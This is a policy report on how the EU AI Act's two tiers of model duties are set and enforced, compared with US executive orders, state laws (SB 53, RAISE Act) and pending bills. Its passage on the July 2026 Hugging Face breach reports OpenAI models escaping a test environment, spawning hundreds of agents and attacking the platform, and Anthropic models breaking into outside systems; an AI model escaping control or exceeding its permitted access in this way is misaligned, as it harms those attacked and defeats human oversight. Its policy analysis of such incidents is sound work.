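In their October 2023 statement, the European AI Forum and the companies Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic proposed dividing models by how openly developers release them. Every developer would document its model and red-team it internally. A developer that published the model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have no further duties. Developers of closed models would also need outside red-teaming before release, regular independent audits afterwards, and a system for reducing risks.

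The Forum reasoned that outsiders can examine an open model, so regulators have less need to. This is a fair argument about hidden flaws such as biased data, and rewarding openness could reduce the secrecy that Stanford CRFM saw as the biggest obstacle to designing tiers. The argument is much weaker for misuse, because a developer that publishes a model's parameters can no longer monitor users, remove a dangerous ability or withdraw the model. Bas disagreed with the Forum, arguing that testing matters most for advanced open models because the developer can do so little after release.

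Recent evidence supports Bas. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that open models were only six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. If a closed model needs strict safeguards today because it can break into networks, an open model may be able to do the same by next summer, and its users will be able to remove the safeguards. Exempting the open model would leave the Commission with no duties to enforce just as the ability becomes available to everyone.

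The proposal would also have been easy to exploit. A developer could have withheld anything it considered a trade secret and still counted as open, even though the Forum itself complained of "open-washing", in which companies describe closed models as open. The adopted law is more cautious. It reduces paperwork for open models in the lower tier but treats open and closed models the same in the upper tier.

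### How many models are above the threshold?

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models that it estimated were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that might have been. It looked at new releases by leading developers, benchmark leaderboards and popular downloads, then estimated each model's compute. It rated only nine of the 33 estimates as highly precise. For eight others, it gave no figure and inferred from the model's quality and the developer's resources that the model had crossed the threshold.

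The list includes two Mistral models, Mistral Large and Mistral Large 2, which Epoch AI estimates were trained with 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. In 2023, some observers wondered whether the negotiators had chosen the threshold to favour European developers, but if these estimates are right, Mistral's models soon exceeded it.

Two research teams have forecast how the number will grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, start from the total compute available for AI, which they expect to grow about fourfold a year. They assume that 40% of it goes into training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divide this training compute among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023, when about 90% went to models that used at least a tenth as much compute as the year's largest. The table gives the median of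 1,000 runs with different assumptions, with the range that contains 90% of the runs in brackets.

| Year | All models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of the year | All models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of the year | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
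| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The forecast's ranges contain the true counts for 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because the forecast was fitted to data from those years. Its estimate for the end of 2024 is better evidence: it gives 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI had found 24 by then.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead projects spending on the largest training run, the number of models close to it, and the total number of notable models each year. If recent trends continue, there would be about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24, and about 235 by 2030, when the largest computing cluster would cost $200 billion. The 2030 forecast falls to 61 if investment stalls at $30 billion and rises to 528 if investment reaches $1 trillion.

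Neither forecast is a count of the models the AI Office will have to supervise. Both rely on a database of notable models, which leaves out lesser-known ones, and neither counts fine-tuned versions separately. But both include some models that will never reach the EU market and older ones that don't have to comply until August 2027.

The number of companies also matters more than the number of models for much of the Office's work. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from 12 developers, within the range of 5 to 15 providers that the Code's drafters assumed. If the same companies keep releasing most of the large models, the Office will have many more reports to read but not many more companies to deal with, though this becomes less certain each year as compute gets cheaper.

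### A fixed threshold or a moving one?

The EU's threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP until the Commission changes it. A moving threshold, set for example at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, would adjust automatically.

A threshold set at a tenth of the largest model's training compute would cover only six of the 25 models with a numerical estimate on Epoch AI's list. The largest is Grok-3, which the American company xAI trained with an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP and released in February 2025, so the threshold would be 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The six models that reach it are Grok-3, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.5, Llama 4 Behemoth, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. GPT-4 and both Mistral models would drop into the lower tier.

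Before Grok-3, the largest estimate was 5 × 10^25 FLOP for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, so the same rule would have set the threshold at 5 × 10^24. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, at 7.9 × 10^24, would have been in the upper tier. xAI's release of Grok-3 would then have raised the threshold ninefold and ended Alibaba's extra duties for that model, even though the model had not changed.

Kumar and Manning find that a moving threshold would cover a steady number of new models, with a median of 14 to 16 a year. The fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP would add about 32 in 2026 and 48 in 2028. They note that the choice between them depends partly on whether the risk comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to the leading models.

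The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which suggests a threshold that moves as models improve. Heim and Koessler read it that way too. But the risks often don't depend on how a model compares with others. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon doesn't become safer when a competitor releases a better model. A relative threshold makes sense only if society learns to defend itself against each generation of models before the next one arrives.

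If the threshold is meant to catch models above a fixed level of ability, it could even need to fall, because better methods reduce the compute needed to reach that level. If that amount halved every year, a model as capable as one trained with 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 would need only 1.25 × 10^24 in December 2026. In 2023, Bas described this reason to lower the threshold and also a reason to raise it, since older models become less worrying as people learn to understand and manage them. Bas suggested starting at 10^24 FLOP, which only seven models then exceeded.

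Heim and Koessler add that the Act gives the Commission confusing guidance on updating the threshold. Article 51 tells it to consider "increased hardware efficiency", but more efficient chips don't change what a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can do. They only let more companies afford to train one, which is a reason to raise the threshold if the aim is to spare small developers.

Ansari reports that more recent advice from Erben and colleagues, who studied how to define and update the EU threshold, is to raise it to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically. On Epoch AI's list, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above that level, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. The Commission has not committed to a new number, but its scientific reports propose a method for identifying high-impact capabilities that could let it rely less on compute.

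Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would let the AI Office concentrate on the largest models, and most of the models no longer covered by the presumption would be old. It would also widen the range of training compute in which an efficient new model can match the leading models without its provider having to notify anyone. The change would therefore be safe only if the Commission tested such models itself and designated them quickly.

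## How are the two sets of duties enforced?

The Commission gained several powers on 2 August 2026, including the power to test models itself. The duties had already applied to providers for a year, but the Commission had not been able to fine companies that ignored them. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that the AI Office, part of the Commission, has sole authority to enforce the rules for models. National authorities supervise most of the products that companies build on those models.

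During that first year the Office relied on voluntary talks. In March 2026 an official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones had hesitated to share information, including the training summary (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The Commission had also planned to use warnings from its scientific panel to monitor models during the year (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*). But it appointed the panel's members only on 1 June 2026, ten months into the year (Future of Life Institute, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*).

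### From a request to a fine

The European Commission still prefers to start with talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. If they are not enough, it has four formal powers:

1. **Information requests (Article 91).** The Commission can demand documentation and anything else it needs to check compliance with Articles 53 and 55.
2. **Evaluations (Article 92).** If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it.
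3. **Corrective measures (Article 93).** The Commission can require a provider to comply or to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can restrict the model's sale in the EU, or have the provider withdraw or recall it.
4. **Fines (Article 101).** The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The percentage becomes the higher limit once a company's turnover passes €500 million. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would exceed €9 billion, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Refusing an information request carries the same maximum of 3% or €15 million, as Mondaq reports, because Article 101 sets a single maximum for all these breaches. The Lawfare article mistakenly gives 1% or €7.5 million for such refusals. That figure comes from Article 99, which covers misleading information given to national authorities and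 to the bodies that certify AI systems.

The European Commission does not have to follow the list in order. Its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), a set of procedural rules that took effect on 10 August, lets it use its other powers before it opens the proceedings that may lead to a fine. In an emergency, the Commission can also order interim measures on preliminary evidence of a breach, in particular to keep a model off the market, which is the closest the Act comes to a veto over a release.

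When the Commission evaluates a model, it can demand the source code, the parameters and access to the servers that run the model. It can get more access than the provider's own staff have. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the testers do, which makes it harder for the company to learn the test questions and prepare its next model for them.

When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had a contract with any model provider in at least the previous 12 months. This protects their independence but could count against some of the most experienced testers, because they work for the leading developers.

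Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings, give it at least 21 days to reply in writing, and grant access to the file on request. The Commission has five years to impose a penalty. It can reopen a closed case if the provider gave it incomplete information, or if the model's systemic risks change substantially.

### Alerts, complaints and whistleblowers

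The scientific panel can request information and formally alert the Office to a possible systemic risk. An alert can lead to an evaluation as well as a designation. The panel's members, listed in the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, include Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who both helped write the Code's safety chapter. By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced any formal alert.

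The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three other channels that the Office opened. People who work with providers can report violations confidentially through a whistleblower tool. Downstream providers can complain about the maker of a model they use, and the Commission must hear them before closing any proceedings it opened because of their complaint. The public can complain about AI systems that the Office supervises.

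The channel for downstream providers covers only breaches of the model rules, as PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains. None of the three channels suits an author who finds that a company has published no training summary. The author is not a downstream provider and is usually not an insider, and the public tool is for complaints about systems. The author can still write to the Office or use the complaints procedure of a company that signed the Code's Copyright chapter.

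### What the 2026 amendment changed

The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act on 27 July 2026, did not change the model duties, the compute threshold or the date enforcement starts. It postponed the rules for sensitive uses such as recruitment to December 2027 and the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products to August 2028.

The main change for model providers is that the Office is now the only supervisor of AI systems they build on their own general-purpose models. For example, it supervises both ChatGPT and the OpenAI model it runs on. If a European software firm builds a recruitment tool on the same model, a national authority supervises the tool and the Office supervises the model. The Office is also now the only supervisor of AI systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

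According to Mondaq, the Office can inspect a company's premises and interview people when it investigates one of these systems, but Mondaq lists no such powers for models. On this account, the Office could enter OpenAI's offices over a suspected breach involving ChatGPT, but would have to rely on documents and tests if the suspected breach involved the underlying model. This gap is odd, since the risks that worry the Office most arise in laboratories.

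### Who signed the Code, and what signing changes

Most providers of the most advanced models have signed the Code of Practice, according to the European Commission. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, as listed in Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). In July 2025 Meta publicly refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI announced that month that it would sign only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the documentation and copyright duties. (The list of more than 180 signatories that the Commission published in 2026 belongs to a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.)

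Signing the Code does not prove compliance (Technology's Legal Edge, *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect*, 2025), but the Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, 2025). Signatories know which measures the Office will check, while the Commission warns in its guidelines that non-signatories should expect more questions. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

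Signing does not protect a company from formal requests, since OpenAI and Anthropic were among the first to receive them.

### The first requests followed the two tiers

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president in charge of technology, told Euractiv on 26 August that the Commission had used the powers that week (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*), which fits Monday 24 August and rules out 29 August. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published the following weekend.

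Reports differ on how many companies received each set of questions. The Commission said it had written to more than 30 companies in total, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Mondaq applies that figure to the questions on copyright and training data alone. But on 9 October Virkkunen said that about 10 companies had received questions on security and about 20 on copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. These numbers roughly add up to the Commission's total, so Mondaq probably mistook the total for the number of companies questioned on copyright and training data.

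| | Questions on baseline duties | Questions on systemic-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | About 20 companies | About 10 companies |
| Reason for choosing them | No detailed training summary and no part in the informal talks | Makers of the most advanced models |
| Subjects | Copyright compliance and training data | Security, outside evaluation, and monitoring after release |
| Legal basis of the duties | Article 53 | Article 55 |

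The second group is the best public indication of how many companies the Office places in the upper tier, and its size is consistent with the Code drafters' estimate. Virkkunen confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies.

The Commission's letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. For AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request but risks a fine if it gives a false answer. The Commission can, however, fine model providers for not responding. It also sent the makers of advanced models guidance on how outsiders should evaluate their models, which partly clarifies a duty that Article 55 leaves vague.

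### The breach of Hugging Face

In mid-July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The models created more than 700 autonomous agents, which worked together on the attack, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Before the break-in, the agents reportedly communicated through RubyGems, a site for sharing software, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests, according to Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

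Lawmakers created the upper tier for these kinds of harm, which are also the first real test of the procedure. OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents voluntarily. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). On 9 October Virkkunen called a special meeting of the scientific panel on loss of control.

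The Commission sent both companies further questions on 6 November. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new models are getting harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by early December, although some news outlets described the requests as an investigation. It had also not announced any fine, corrective measure or Article 92 evaluation of a model. According to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, it planned to open proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

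The main legal dispute is whether the Act applies to the escapes at all. Some lawyers conclude that it does not, because of the research exemption in Article 2(8). According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

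The official's reading makes practical sense but has little support in the text. A provider places a model on the market by supplying it to others, and an escape hardly counts as supplying it. The official's reading is also narrower than that of Virkkunen, who says the rules cover a model's whole life.

The Commission would have a stronger case if OpenAI was already selling a model from the same pre-training run in the EU. The Commission's guidelines count the two versions as one model, so the test version could fall under the duties of the version on sale. One of the Commission's questions is which models were involved, and the answer could decide the case. Bloomberg's sources suggest a related argument, that the escapes show a failure to assess risks during internal research.

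The date is another difficulty, because the breach happened about two weeks before the Commission could fine a model provider. The duties already applied, but OpenAI could argue that a fine for events in July would be retroactive. The Commission would have a stronger case over anything that happened after 2 August, such as an incomplete answer or a failure to fix the weakness.

### Does the Office have enough staff?

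The AI Office had more than 140 staff before enforcement began. Over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, according to Virkkunen's reply to the European Parliament, which Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. If the upper tier has about ten providers, the unit has roughly four people for each. The unit's staff have to read safety frameworks and Model Reports, follow up on incidents, and look for dangerous models that no provider has notified the Office about.

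The Office is getting more staff, but sources differ on when. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*, describes 38 additional people as a new team ready for the start of enforcement. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission has only advertised the posts and expects about 40 to become available during 2027. The posts are in the safety unit and a second unit that handles regulation and compliance, which together employ 71 people. Politis describes the recruitment in more detail, so its account is probably right and the Office handled the summer's incidents without the new staff. Even if every new post went to the safety unit, it would have about 80 people, short of the 100 that the Code's drafters recommended.

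The Hugging Face case suggests that the Office can ask the right questions but is slow to get complete information. It sent its first formal requests within three weeks of gaining its powers, but did not send detailed questions about the incidents until roughly sixteen weeks after the breach.

Virkkunen admitted in November that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overview and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. More staff would not solve that problem, but they could check more often whether a company's monitoring works.

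Much of the upper tier still depends on what providers report about themselves. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, The Future Society and two other organisations therefore call for the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. Researchers including Stuart Russell supported the letter. The Commission is building secure test environments so that it can examine the most advanced models itself, and says it is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about these environments. It has not said when they will be ready.

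## What has the United States done instead?

The United States has no federal law on foundation models. Its rules come from a 2023 executive order that lasted less than fifteen months, laws in three states, and voluntary commitments companies made to the White House. Nearly all of them concern only the most advanced models, and the usual threshold is 10^26 FLOP of training compute, ten times the EU's. Developers of models below that threshold have almost no duties comparable to the EU's baseline duties. The main exception is a California law on training data.

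### The 2023 executive order

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, while the EU's negotiators were still discussing Spain's first outline of an upper tier. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. A company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how it protected the model's parameters from theft, and the results of red-teaming.

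For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations. A separate threshold makes sense because specialised biology models need far less compute than language models. ESM3, a protein model that the EU's rules do not cover, took about 10^24 operations to train, about ten times the American threshold.

The order required reports but no safeguards, so a company could have reported an alarming test result and released the model anyway. The figures were also provisional, since the Commerce Department was supposed to write its own definitions. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule for quarterly reports, but it never finished the rule. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Ansari points out that the order, like the AI Act, had no trigger based on the compute a model uses when it runs.

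### SB 1047 and the veto

California's legislature tried a much stricter approach in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. The bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

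If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state's attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, or 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $100 million of compute, the limits would have been $10 million and $30 million.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where people used a model. It would have applied strict standards to a large model even for basic tasks, but none to a smaller model that handled sensitive data or critical decisions.

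Newsom's first objection is a reason to cover more models, and the second is a reason to regulate uses, as the European Commission's 2021 draft did. The law he signed exactly a year later does neither. It keeps the 10^26 FLOP trigger and reserves most of its duties for companies with high revenue. The biggest change was that developers' duties became lighter, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as the stricter version of the new law. The lighter duties probably explain Newsom's change of mind better than the reasons in his veto message.

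After the governor vetoed SB 1047, a group of experts wrote him a study of frontier AI that emphasised transparency. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the study may have encouraged Senator Scott Wiener, SB 1047's sponsor, to base his next bill on its findings.

### California's two tiers

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The AGORA database of AI laws reproduces its text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law uses the term "foundation model", which the EU abandoned, and defines it much as the European Parliament did in June 2023.

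A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 FLOP, including the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The revenue can come from any business, so a carmaker with that much revenue would be in the upper tier as soon as it started training such a model.

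Every frontier developer must:

- publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, stating its website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use;
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury;
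- avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers.

A large frontier developer must also:

- write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, secures unreleased parameters and manages the internal use of its models;
- add summaries of its risk assessments to the transparency report, and state how far outside evaluators took part;
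- send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months;
- give safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers inside the company.

California's definition of "catastrophic risk" is much narrower than the EU's definition of systemic risk. It covers only risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. California's definition does not include large-scale manipulation, one of the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice.

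The lower tier is weak. Most of the information in the basic transparency report would appear on an ordinary product page. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only against large frontier developers. A smaller developer that failed to report an incident would break the law but not face that penalty, although its safety staff could still sue over retaliation.

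In the upper tier, California's SB 53 requires more public disclosure than the EU's rules do. A large developer must publish its whole framework, apart from redactions such as trade secrets, and explain any material change within 30 days. Signatories to the EU's Code send their frameworks to the AI Office and publish summaries only where necessary. Journalists and researchers may therefore learn more under the California law, but the state itself learns less because SB 53 gives no agency the power to test a model. The law also sets no minimum level of safety, so a weak framework is enough to comply as long as it covers the listed topics and the developer follows it.

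California's definition of an incident is narrow too, as the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which involved OpenAI models, illustrates. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and neither was reported. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside an evaluation meant to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI said that the breach happened during an internal test that prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). So even if the models were above 10^26 FLOP, the company could argue that it owed California no report. By contrast, a signatory to the EU's Code has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone is hurt.

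The legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need more legislation. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify this. Only the legislature can change the definitions, whereas the European Commission can amend its threshold by delegated act.

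### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, only after lawmakers agreed to amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

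New York's amended RAISE Act has the same two tiers as SB 53, with thresholds of 10^26 FLOP of training compute and $500 million in annual revenue. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the first version defined the largest developers by compute. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The amendments, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, still go beyond California's law in several ways. Frontier developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will receive the reports and can add reporting requirements by regulation. Large developers must pay for the office's work.

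A large developer must also file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, and renew it every two years. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts. The office does not assess the model before accepting the statement, so this is registration rather than licensing. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue. The office must publish the names of the large developers that have filed, so New York may have a public list of its upper tier before the EU does.

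Illinois has a similar law. It is the only one of the three that requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms that all three states had enacted their laws by October 2026.

### Voluntary commitments in Washington

The Trump administration has opposed such state laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts this opposition with 2023, when OpenAI called for licensing powerful models. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). But only Congress can pass a national law that displaces state laws, so SB 53 has remained in force.

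The administration has relied largely on voluntary measures. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to set up a framework under which developers can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing.

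The government has had other ways to put pressure on companies, such as export controls. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the government lifted these controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, around the beginning of July, which ended a standoff with the company. The article also reports that officials were considering an independent regulator modelled on the body that polices American stockbrokers.

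In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. It mainly commits them to measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The White House has since set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for hiring the external auditors. The accord goes further on audits than California's law, which only requires a large developer to describe how it uses third parties. However, no one can fine a company for breaking the accord.

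Critics had made this objection before the signing. On 16 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to the Senate that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". They asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal law that leaves states free to go further. The breaches by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models that summer partly support them, because both companies had already published safety frameworks, which did not prevent the incidents.

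### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026 Congress had three main proposals for frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

**The FRONTIER Act.** Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the first version in July. That text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), starts at 10^26 FLOP and then sorts developers by their money over the previous three years:

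- A **large frontier developer** has had more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish and follow a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it does.
- A **very large frontier developer** has had more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. An organisation licensed by the Commerce Department must also assess whether its safeguards are adequate.

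The July text defines "adequate", which neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code does. It requires the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. This leaves less to the developer's judgement, but a developer could still argue that an extremely useful model justifies an extremely large risk.

The definition of an incident is also broader than California's, since any theft of parameters or loss of control counts, even if nobody is hurt. However, the regulator could raise the compute and money thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let developers build dangerous models with 10^25 FLOP, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

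The Commerce Secretary could restrict a model in an imminent emergency, and a violation could cost up to $10 million per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). The July text would also have stopped states from creating new duties of this kind. In November, Trahan proposed a revised version that would let stronger state laws stand. Obernolte has not formally joined it. Hashim and colleagues call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

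Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would introduce a licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model and independent organisations do the testing. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect make the administration's current approach official, which suggests that they see the reviews as less voluntary than the June order implies.

Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy have published the **SAFE AI Act** as a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The government's AI testing centre could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people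 in control of the work, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Emergency powers would apply almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months.

| Measure | Trigger | Covered party | Main duties | Penalties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Over 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Companies training such models | Report training, security and red-team results | None set in the order | Revoked January 2025 |
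| California SB 1047 | Over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training cost | Developers of such models | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, yearly audit, no release at unreasonable risk | Up to 10% of training-compute cost, then 30% | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 FLOP; upper tier also over $500 million in yearly revenue | Frontier developers; large frontier developers | Basic model facts and incident reports; upper tier also a published framework and risk summaries | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only | In force |
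| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Close to SB 53, plus 72-hour incident reports and registration of large developers | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Over 10^26 FLOP; upper tiers by revenue and AI spending | Frontier, large and very large developers | Published framework and yearly audit; licensed outside assessment for the largest | Up to $10 million per violation per day in an emergency | Revised version proposed |
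| MONITOR Act | Advanced AI models | Their developers | Outside testing and federal approval before release | Government can refuse release | Introduced |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models | Their developers | Government evaluators, binding standards, possible limits on growth in capabilities | Blocked release; liability to third parties | Discussion draft |
| White House accord | Signature | Six companies | Internal and external safety auditors | None | Signed September 2026 |

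Several narrower bills are also pending. The American AI Security Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models for a 30-day review before release. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach. However, the bill might not have covered that breach, which began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and only incidents outside structured testing.

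Anthropic has sent Congress its own draft AI safety bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the company's underlying framework would cover developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

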